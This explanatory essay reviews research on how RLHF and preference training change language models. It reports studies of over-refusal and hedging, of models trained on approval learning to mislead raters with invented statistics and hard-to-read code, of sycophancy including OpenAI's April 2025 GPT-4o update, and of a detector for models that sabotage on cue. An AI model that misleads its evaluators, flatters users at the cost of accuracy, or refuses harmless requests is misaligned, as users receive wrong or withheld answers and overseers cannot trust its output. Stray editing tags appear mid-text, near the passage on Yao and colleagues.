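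Developers have also changed the training. In the RLHF stage of Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues penalised answers in proportion to their length to encourage concise replies. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3 chose a version that was better at mathematics, coding and reasoning over those with the highest chat scores.

Lambert objects to the idea that RLHF is "just style transfer" because it treats style as trivial. Style affects how much a reader takes in, and people pay for books that retell known material well. Llama 3's chat models ranked very high on Arena, which Lambert attributes to answers that were more succinct and clever than those of other models at the time. So voters don't always reward length, and a well-judged style improves the answer for the user. This is a good defence of interaction quality, but a win rate doesn't measure knowledge, and style can also make a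 wrong answer more convincing.

### Refusals and toxicity

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, and that it followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often on sensitive subjects such as self-harm and medical advice. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that tend to draw out abusive continuations, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

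These gains can't all be attributed to human preferences. GPT-4 had a different base model, and its training included rule-based rewards as well as RLHF. For the rule-based rewards, a copy of GPT-4 used a rubric written by the developers to classify each answer as, for example, a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe reply. Training rewarded refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Part of the safety signal therefore came from the developers' rules, without anyone comparing two answers.

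The second half of that reward was meant to counter over-refusal. OpenAI found that RLHF could make a model refuse innocent requests or hedge excessively. An early version of GPT-4 declined to say where to find cheap cigarettes, while a later version warned about smoking and then suggested a local tobacco shop. A refusal rate on harmful requests means little without the rate on harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful requests.

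InstructGPT had a related fault of hedging on easy questions. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that no one could accurately predict the outcome and listed factors such as the density of the ball. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came from their own instructions, which told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. The criterion was sensible, but applying it to every kind of question through a reward model made InstructGPT harder to use on easy ones.

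InstructGPT improved less in safety than in ease of use. When prompted to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. This advantage disappeared without the prompt, and when asked for toxic text, InstructGPT wrote much more of it than GPT-3 did. Because it had learned to follow instructions, it could be safer or more harmful depending on what the user asked for. On two tests of social bias, it was no better than GPT-3.

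The SFT model was the least toxic of the three 175-billion-parameter models in this comparison. But its continuations fitted the prompts worst, and raters liked them least, perhaps because many were very short or broken.

Toxicity is also only a rough stand-in for harm. Ouyang and colleagues first asked contractors to mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but stopped because this required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. They then asked narrower questions, such as whether an answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. Most of these problems were too rare in responses to customers' prompts to show a difference between models.

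### Steadiness across wordings and tasks

People who call an assistant predictable often mean that they no longer have to search for the right phrasing. The win rates partly support this, since InstructGPT did not need the prefix that GPT-3 did. But results are less favourable on tests that reword the same question.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews earlier measurements and concludes that instruction tuning raises average scores but does little to reduce sensitivity to wording. In one of the studies reviewed, Llama 2 70B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, scored 9% with the worst wording and about 55% with the best. In Sadrieh's own experiments, on average, 54% of the variation in results came from how particular wordings combined with particular questions. A wording that works for one question may therefore fail on the next, so users can't learn one good wording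 and rely on it.

Other studies disagree about whether tuned models are less sensitive to prompt changes than base models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 open models on multiple-choice questions, with small changes such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". It measured how much these changes altered the influence of word combinations on the model's output. Chat models were less sensitive than base models by this measure, although many of these influences shifted even when the chosen answer stayed the same. By contrast, *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) found that conventionally tuned models were often more sensitive than the base model, including Llama 3 8B on every training dataset tried.

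The two results come from different models and measures, and neither isolates the preference stage, so the evidence that preference training itself makes models steadier across wordings is weak. Model size has a more consistent effect within some families. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026), the small Qwen3-1.7B had search-ranking scores from 0.20 to 0.48, on a scale from 0 to 1, across ten paraphrases of one instruction. Larger Qwen3 models varied much less.

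There is better evidence that RLHF helps with unfamiliar tasks. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT and RLHF versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, with GPT-4 as judge. The RLHF models were better on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. When models trained to summarize Reddit posts had to summarize news articles, both kinds got worse by about the same amount. But the RLHF model kept far more of its performance on instructions with several dependent steps, which differed most from the training data. This may help to explain why RLHF models cope well with the varied requests of real users.

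### Narrower output

One drawback of RLHF in the same experiments was less varied summaries. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much they differed. The RLHF model's summaries were much more alike than the SFT model's in both wording and meaning, though a test of whether they contradicted each other found no clear difference. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. The researchers saw no meaningful loss of variety in instruction following, but suspected their measures worked poorly on long answers.

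According to the formula for the best trained model, a higher β should keep the model closer to its SFT version and so preserve variety. But when Kirk and colleagues raised β, both quality and the variety of answers to each prompt fell. They could not explain this result, which is another case of real training departing from the formula.

Narrowing can start before the preference stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measured it in two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, trained with the same sequence of methods on different data. The table shows how much the average difference in meaning between answers to the same prompt changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's level.

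| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think model's SFT data came from only two other models, and the Think model lost most of its variety imitating them. That left little for DPO to remove. The Instruct model used a broader mixture of data and lost much more variety during DPO. (Its SFT stage started from the Think model's, so the 38% loss includes some recovery.) A version trained only with reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO, kept 93% of its variety.

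These results help reconcile studies that attribute the loss of variety to different training stages. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After DPO, repeated answers to the same question all had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

Some loss of variety is an improvement, because a model that stops giving wrong answers also becomes less varied. The Olmo 3 study separated this effect by measuring variety among correct answers alone. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it did not come from eliminating wrong answers. On short programming problems, only 38% remained. In story writing, where variety is desirable, the finished models beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons but lost 63% of their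 variety.

Narrowness is a serious fault when the task calls for variation. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of tries when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 tries. It switched to B when the percentages were swapped, so the instruction did affect the output. When asked to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

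Jang and colleagues also followed OLMo 2, an earlier family from Olmo 3's developer, through its training. They measured the gap between the requested distribution and the model's answers on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). The gap grew from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. It also more than doubled in a Mistral model whose developer describes only SFT, with no RLHF. This suggests that preference training widens the gap but isn't its only cause.

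Their work also shows that a model that gives a narrow range of answers can still change them when the prompt changes slightly. When GPT-4o played the same survey respondent 50 times, it gave the same answer every time for 57% of the combinations of person and question. When Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options and the wording of the questions, the answers spread out and the error against real survey results fell by 21%. A user who always types the same words would find such a model highly predictable, but one who rephrases the question might not.

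### Raters' taste for the typical

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that some of the narrowing comes from the raters. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so they may favour the more typical of two equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

r(y) = u(y) + α × log p₀(y)

where u is the answer's true usefulness, p₀ is its probability under the starting model, and α is the strength of the taste for typical text. Putting this reward into the solution for the best trained model gives

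p\*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^γ × exp(u(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If α is zero, equally useful answers keep their original odds relative to one another. If α is positive, γ is greater than 1 and the most likely of them gain probability at the expense of the others. For example, suppose three equally good jokes start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and α is 0.57. With β = 1, their probabilities become 59%, 27% and 14%. With β = 0.1, they become 97%, 3% and 0.2%, so the model almost always tells the first joke even though no rater thought it was funnier.

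To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset in which raters had scored both answers as equally correct. They then tested whether the answer that was more probable under a base model also got the higher helpfulness score. The more probable answer tended to score higher, and α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. But equally correct answers may not be equally useful. If more typical answers are also clearer, part of α reflects sound judgment by the raters rather than bias.

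Their measurements of Tülu 3 also show that this taste can explain only part of the loss of variety. On a poetry task, the variety score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, the preference stage. Most of the drop came during SFT, which uses no comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five stories, each with its probability, instead of one. This kept Tülu 3's variety at about 30% after DPO. In one example, they asked a model for a story opening with "Without a goodbye". Three times it wrote that a woman named Elara had vanished and that her side of the bed was cold. With the new prompt, it wrote about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing mid-song.

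Asking for probabilities may add little to asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about the same as simply asking for all the answers, or worse. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities when asked for a plain list and 87% when also asked for probabilities, while a small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities. Zhang and colleagues' human raters found little difference for jokes, scoring the variety of plain lists at 2.93 out of 4 and of lists with probabilities at 3.01, though the gap was wider for poems and stories. Both kinds of list recover variety that asking for one answer doesn't bring out, so at least some of the narrowing is in what the model produces by default, not in what it can write.

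## Answers that convince and answers that are correct

Raters prefer typical text, so training on their choices makes a model's answers less varied. If raters also prefer confident or agreeable text, the same training could make the answers less accurate. The common claim relies on a similar assumption in its second premise, which is that raters judge ease, tone and apparent quality better than they judge correctness.

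### Correctness, verdicts and rewards

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three scores for the same answer. The first is its true correctness, which careful experts with no time limit could establish at great expense. The second is the verdict of an ordinary rater, who has a few minutes and may miss things. The third is the training reward, which only imitates the rater's verdict. A wrong answer that convinces the rater can therefore also earn a high reward.

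Training on imperfect ratings can still make a model more accurate. Suppose a model answers correctly 50% of the time, makes obvious mistakes 40% of the time and makes subtle ones 10% of the time. Raters approve 80% of both the correct answers and the subtle mistakes, but only 20% of the obvious mistakes. If the reward equals the approval rate and β is 0.2, the formula for the best trained model gives 81% correct answers, 3% obvious mistakes and 16% subtle ones.

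Accuracy has risen by 31 points, but the share of wrong answers that raters approve has also risen, from 32% to 70%, because most of the remaining mistakes are subtle. Training on approval can therefore make a model more accurate while making its mistakes harder to catch, so an experiment has to measure both.

### How an assertive tone hides errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied which errors crowdworkers notice. One group gave 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides an overall score from 1 to 5, while another group marked ten kinds of error in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the material in the request also lowered it, but by much less. A model could therefore raise its score more by never refusing than by getting its facts right.

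In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used the prompt to instruct models either to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or to be cautious and uncertain, as if they didn't know the topic. Crowdworkers saw only the answers and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a sample themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

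| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. If crowdworkers had simply been careless, they would have missed errors at a similar rate in every type of answer, and their ranking would have matched the researchers'. The hesitant answers did contain fewer errors, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The exact rates are uncertain because the researchers checked only 300 answers across five kinds of prompt and acknowledge that they weren't strictly unbiased judges.

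Complex language did not have the same effect. Crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones, although the researchers found fewer in the complex answers.

Assertive answers also tended to get higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68), so a reward model could learn to favour assertiveness. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat, an RLHF model, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers scored equally well. They call this preliminary because the models differed in other ways. The Qwen proxy that Wang and colleagues trained overvalued confident, specific answers, which is more direct evidence that a learned reward can have this bias.

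### Training a model to win approval

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF teaches a model to exploit raters' weaknesses even when nobody intends it to. They used two tasks in which a program could determine the correct answer, so they could check people's verdicts against it.

For reading comprehension, the researchers used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to imitate human answers and arguments, then applied PPO with one of two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments about these passages, and the other on general votes on Arena.

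For programming, the researchers used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder and APPS, a set of problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. They had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they simulated one. In a pilot study, raters had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with human verdicts almost as well as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63).

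The final judges were 35 experienced readers hired through Upwork and 10 students who knew Python. They judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. They had three minutes for a reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

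| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance. The last row covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase there comes from how the model presented its mistakes. Raters put in at least as much effort after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions both before and after, and on programs they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

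Changes in the model's arguments explain this. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, it argued consistently for its choice, using invented statistics that looked relevant or quotations selected to support it. Its programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on their own tests. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed every test that the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The program written before RLHF for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

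Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Raters approved far fewer wrong answers than they had when the reward imitated their verdicts, so PPO itself didn't cause the problem. But in the reading task this reward ignored the quality of the argument, and the model's explanations were so unconvincing that raters often chose "unsure". A reader who needs to know why an answer is right would want the explanation to be rewarded too.

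### What the reward model could see

A later examination of the code weakens part of this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that neither reward model for the reading task received the passage. Each was given only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so neither could check the argument against the text.

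The language model had little more information, because the training code cut each passage to at most 482 tokens. When Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions, it rated 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer. In their reproduction, the trained models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. When the model can't find the answer and the judge can't check it, training can teach the model little except how to sound right.

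Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Arena-style reward, giving both models the full passage. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and asked the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the other changes but shortened the passages and hid them from the reward model again, accuracy stayed close to chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from access to the passage.

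According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the missing information as a deliberate design choice, since real raters often can't read everything either. This is true of some human feedback, but the original researchers didn't mention in their paper that the reward model never saw the passages, and they presented the training as standard practice. Chandna and colleagues think the reported effects are probably much too large, though they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

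The human results still describe the models that people judged. The raters had the passages, and they approved more wrong answers after RLHF. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat that study, so nobody knows whether the remaining mistakes of their 72% model would be easier or harder to catch. They didn't retrain the programming model either. For that model, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

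The corrected experiment is more relevant to the common claim than the original. Once a reward model trained on preferences had the evidence needed to tell right answers from wrong ones, it raised accuracy by 23 points. The original experiment also used small, old models and hurried judges, so the size of the effect on raters may not carry over to current systems.

### When raters reward agreement

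A model can also win approval through sycophancy, which means fitting an answer to what the user wants to hear even when that makes the answer less accurate. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. In existing preference data, an answer that matched the user's views was more likely to be preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one, and optimizing answers against a reward model sometimes made them less truthful.

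Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this bias changes a model. Suppose a user states something false. Let q be the probability that the starting model agrees. Let m₁ be the average of exp(reward/β) over its agreeing answers and m₀ the same average over its corrections. The solution for the best trained model then gives

new probability of agreeing = q × m₁ / (q × m₁ + (1 − q) × m₀)

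Training makes agreement more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If every agreeing answer earns half a point more than every correction, a model that agrees 30% of the time before training will agree 41% of the time at β = 1 and 98% at β = 0.1. A model that starts at 1% reaches only 1.6% at β = 1, so firm knowledge of the answer largely protects against the increase. Stronger optimization removes much of this protection, and at β = 0.1 the same model would agree 60% of the time.

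Training can also make a type of answer more common even when its average reward is lower. Suppose corrections all earn 0, while 95% of agreeing answers earn −0.5 and 5% earn 3. Agreeing answers then have the lower average. If they start at 30% of all answers, training at β = 10 makes them slightly rarer, but training at β = 1 raises them to 40%, because the few that earn 3 become much more common.

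Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with a user's mistaken belief above correction. They added a mistaken belief to factual questions, and a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and decreased it on the others.

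The reward models scored the correction higher on most prompts, which is evidence that preferences contain some information about truth. But they scored the user's error higher a third of the time, which makes the reward a poor guide when the user is wrong.

The bias may depend on who rates the answers. A rater may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because the rater shares the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback will favor sycophancy more when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because that person holds the belief in question. They didn't test this, but an incident at OpenAI is consistent with the conjecture.

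### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

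The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It presents this as an early assessment and hasn't published an experiment that separates the causes. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

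OpenAI's pre-release tests had the same problem as the training signal. The update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks and went ahead based on the users' response. Users' approval won't reveal sycophancy in a model that has learned to please them. OpenAI has since said that it will include sycophancy in its release checks and can block a release over behaviour even when user tests look good.

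The incident is evidence against one kind of feedback more than against preference training in general. OpenAI said its main reward had until then limited sycophancy. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish ratings by users, who judge answers to their own questions, from ratings by hired annotators.

### Sycophancy before the preference stage

Two studies from late 2026 question whether preference training is the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) tests three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. One test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question as the user pushes back. In another, the user states an opinion and asks the model to choose between two positions. A third measures whether the model responds to requests for advice by flattering the user, avoiding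 direct guidance or accepting the user's premises. The table shows scores averaged across the three models, in percent; higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| | Base | SFT | Preference stage | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 68 | 55 | 52 | 52 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 72 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| Flatters or spares the user | 47 | 78 | 79 | 78 |

The large increases in sycophancy came with SFT. The preference stage raised it in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. The biggest late increase was in Olmo 3, which sided with the user's opinion 82% of the time after DPO and 94% after the final stage, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

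Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of the sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that they could adjust to make the model more or less sycophantic, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. The four datasets that activated it most strongly were all SFT datasets. They point out that this is a correlation and doesn't prove that those datasets caused the behaviour.

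These results don't rule out human preferences as a cause of flattery either. SFT data such as Olmo 3's can include answers from models already trained on preferences, so a model may learn flattery by imitating those answers.

text's absence of any, so none needs justifying.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) separate two things that most tests mix together, how strongly a model favours its own answer and how much a user's suggestion weakens that preference. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models and measured the probability of each option. A model's lead is the natural logarithm of the probability of its own answer divided by the probability of the option the user suggests. If these are 80% and 10%, the lead is 2.08. The push is the amount by which the suggestion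 reduces the lead. A push of 1.5 would leave this answer unchanged but would overturn one with a lead of 1. A trained model may therefore change its answer less often than its base model because it starts with larger leads, not because the user influences it less.

Measured this way, deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining. Every base model, like the models trained from it, gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. But when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers. Every trained version, including those trained with SFT alone, gave up its answer more often than its base model did, even when the two had started equally firm. If the user named another option, most trained models abandoned firm answers almost as readily as weak ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance, since a model that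 was weighing evidence should give up weak answers more readily.

In Yang and colleagues' test, by contrast, base models abandoned correct answers more often than trained ones did. The two studies used different methods. Yang and colleagues had users escalate from a simple denial to arguments and citations, and a language model judged the replies, while Yao and colleagues used a short objection and fixed options. When continuing a text, a base model may accept a persuasive argument in it but ignore a bare objection.

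Sycophancy remained common in open models tested in late 2026. The finished models in Yang and colleagues' study abandoned between 43% and 68% of their correct answers under pressure. These models are all small, and the rates may differ considerably in the largest commercial systems. Yang and colleagues also cite studies in which sycophantic models misled novices who were solving problems and made people more overconfident, more dependent on the model and less inclined to act for the good of others.

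### Better-informed raters, more time and help from models

If raters reward convincing errors because they can't spot them, better conditions for judging should improve the training signal. The clearest gain so far comes from providing more information. In Chandna and colleagues' experiment, the language model reached 72% accuracy when both it and the reward model had the passage, and learned almost nothing otherwise. The judge was a reward model, but a human rater would also have trouble checking answers without the passage.

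Expertise and care also seem to help, since Hosking and colleagues found many more errors than their crowdworkers did. They recommend using either a selected group of trained and well-motivated raters or several raters per answer. That may not be enough for hard tasks. Wen and colleagues trained their raters, dropped the weakest and paid for accuracy, but the remaining raters still approved nearly half of the incorrect programs the model wrote after RLHF.

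More time should help in principle, since the correct answers in QuALITY come from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. But Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time allowed, so we can't tell from their study how much of the effect three more minutes would remove. More time also can't make up for missing information. The people whose judgments trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit, yet that reward led to the largest rise in wrong verdicts, probably because the reward model wasn't given the passage.

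Language models can assist raters by splitting a task into parts, generating tests, writing critiques or debating each other. Wen and colleagues point out that, apart from one early study of critiques, most work on these methods hadn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors. They cite one experiment in which two-turn debates didn't help people answer hard reading questions, and another in which debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers.

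Reading a model's internal activity did not remove the need for better judges. Wen and colleagues adapted a detector that had been almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model trained to sabotage on cue, scoring 99.3% on a scale where chance is 50%. It did little better than chance at spotting incorrect programs from their RLHF model.

Developers can also correct the reward instead of the rater. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. In the example where agreeing answers earned half a point too much, the penalty is half a point. Shapira and colleagues haven't tried this exact correction in training, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy when a reward model chose among sampled answers. The penalty applies only when the user is wrong, so using it requires determining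 which of the user's beliefs are false and whether the answer endorses them.

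## Capability: what a model can do and what it shows

The third premise of the common claim is that training only shifts probability among answers the model can already give. Whether this improves the model's capability depends on what "can" means. A model that solves a problem once in fifty tries can solve it in one sense, but nobody would rely on its answer.

### Four measures of capability

The simplest measure of capability is how often a model answers a plain request correctly in one try. This is close to what most users experience. But a low score may mean that the model lacks the skill or that the request didn't bring it out. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if a prompt or an adjustment to the model's internal activity can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. For a capability to count as latent, the average score must also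 stay well above a baseline when the wording changes slightly, so one lucky phrasing isn't enough.

A prompt that includes solved problems, like the few-shot prompts described earlier, removes some of this ambiguity because it shows the model what an answer looks like and often how to reason towards it. If the score rises sharply, the model had a skill that the plain request did not elicit.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then

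pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try, its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is 99.4%. Training that raises the chance per try to 80% adds 78 points to pass@1 but less than one point to pass@256.

A model that scores 2% on a test may have a 2% chance of solving each question, or it may always solve 2% of the questions and never solve the rest. In the second case, pass@256 is still 2%. Pass@k also depends on how randomly the model samples, because a model that always picks its most likely token gives the same answer every time. On multiple-choice tests, pass@k at high k mostly measures luck, because random guessing among four options succeeds at least once in 16 tries 99% of the time.

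The value of a high pass@256 depends on whether someone can pick out the correct answer. A programmer with a good set of tests can run all 256 programs and keep one that passes, but a patient with 256 conflicting diagnoses isn't helped by the extra answers because they have no similar way to check them.

A fourth measure is how much information it takes to bring out a skill. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains it with two people, Alice and Bob, who have copies of the same model. Alice sends Bob the correct answers to a series of training examples, and both update their models after each one. If the model gives an answer probability p, sending it takes −log₂ p bits, so Alice needs fewer bits as the model improves. The excess description length is the total number of bits she sends minus the number she would need to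 send the same number of new answers using the final model.

Suppose a model's loss per answer starts at 4 bits and ends at 1. If one model's loss falls quickly, with values of 4, 2, 1 and 1 bits on successive examples, the total excess over the final loss is 4 bits. If another model's loss falls steadily over 1,000 examples, the excess is about 1,500 bits. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but the slower one had to take in far more information. Donoway and colleagues use this difference to distinguish eliciting a latent skill from teaching a new one. The distinction matters for safety because someone with little data and computing power may be able to elicit a dangerous skill that they couldn't teach. Their definition covers training on labelled examples, so it doesn't apply directly to RLHF.

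The four measures can give conflicting results for the same training. Suppose a 500-character (4,000-bit) prompt with a worked solution raises the untrained model's score from 2% to 75%.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try, plain request | 2% | 80% | Very large |
| One try, worked prompt | 75% | 80% | Small |
| Pass@256, plain request | 99.4% | Nearly 100% | Almost none |
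| Information needed to reach 75% | At most 4,000 bits | None | Saves a short prompt |

This table is consistent with both the claim that training "only unlocked" the skill and the claim that it made the model forty times better.

### GPT-4's exams before and after RLHF

The best-known evidence that RLHF leaves capability unchanged comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams to the GPT-4 base model and to the version trained with RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam performance comes mainly from pretraining. The two versions' scores differed much more on some individual exams.

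| Exam | Questions | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| AMC 12 (school mathematics contest) | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 100 | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% |

After RLHF, GPT-4's scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15. It answered eight more questions correctly in chemistry and four fewer in microeconomics. Chance could produce differences of that size, so they don't show that RLHF changed the model's knowledge of either subject. Elsewhere in its report, OpenAI lists GPT-4 at 90.0% on the same microeconomics questions, probably from a run in which the model was given the exam's images.

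The average is also less precise than it looks, because every exam counts equally, whatever its length. Three extra correct answers on the AMC 12 raised it by 0.43 points, more than the difference between the two models. If every question counted equally, the RLHF version would score about 0.2 points below the base model instead of 0.3 points above it. With either weighting, there is no clear overall change on this kind of test.

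The choice of test matters because the prompt supplied much of what assistant training is supposed to teach. OpenAI's sample prompt for art history contains five solved problems, each with an explanation and a closing line that gives the letter of the answer. GPT-4 then wrote an explanation for a new problem, and OpenAI took its choice of letter from there. A base model does well here because it only has to continue a pattern. It doesn't have to interpret a plain request, choose a suitable length or stop at the right point. Multiple choice also removes differences in how well the model presents its answer.

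OpenAI didn't compare the two versions on the exams' free-response questions because its prompts probably favoured a model that follows instructions.

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compares the GPT-4 base model with the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023, and shows a difference that the exams leave out. The comparison uses MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. With three sample answers in its prompt, the base model scored 6.50, while the released model scored 8.99. The released model led by one point on the opening request (8.96 against 7.96) and by four points on the follow-up (9.03 against 5.04).

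Part of the gap on follow-ups comes from the prompt, whose examples were all single exchanges. When Zhao and colleagues gave a small Llama model two-turn examples instead, its follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. GPT-4 may also favour answers in its own style. Even so, a model that matches its assistant version on exams can be much worse in conversation.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of learning from preferences, since the finished GPT-4 had also gone through other training. One stage could have raised the exam scores while another lowered them.

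### The superficial alignment hypothesis

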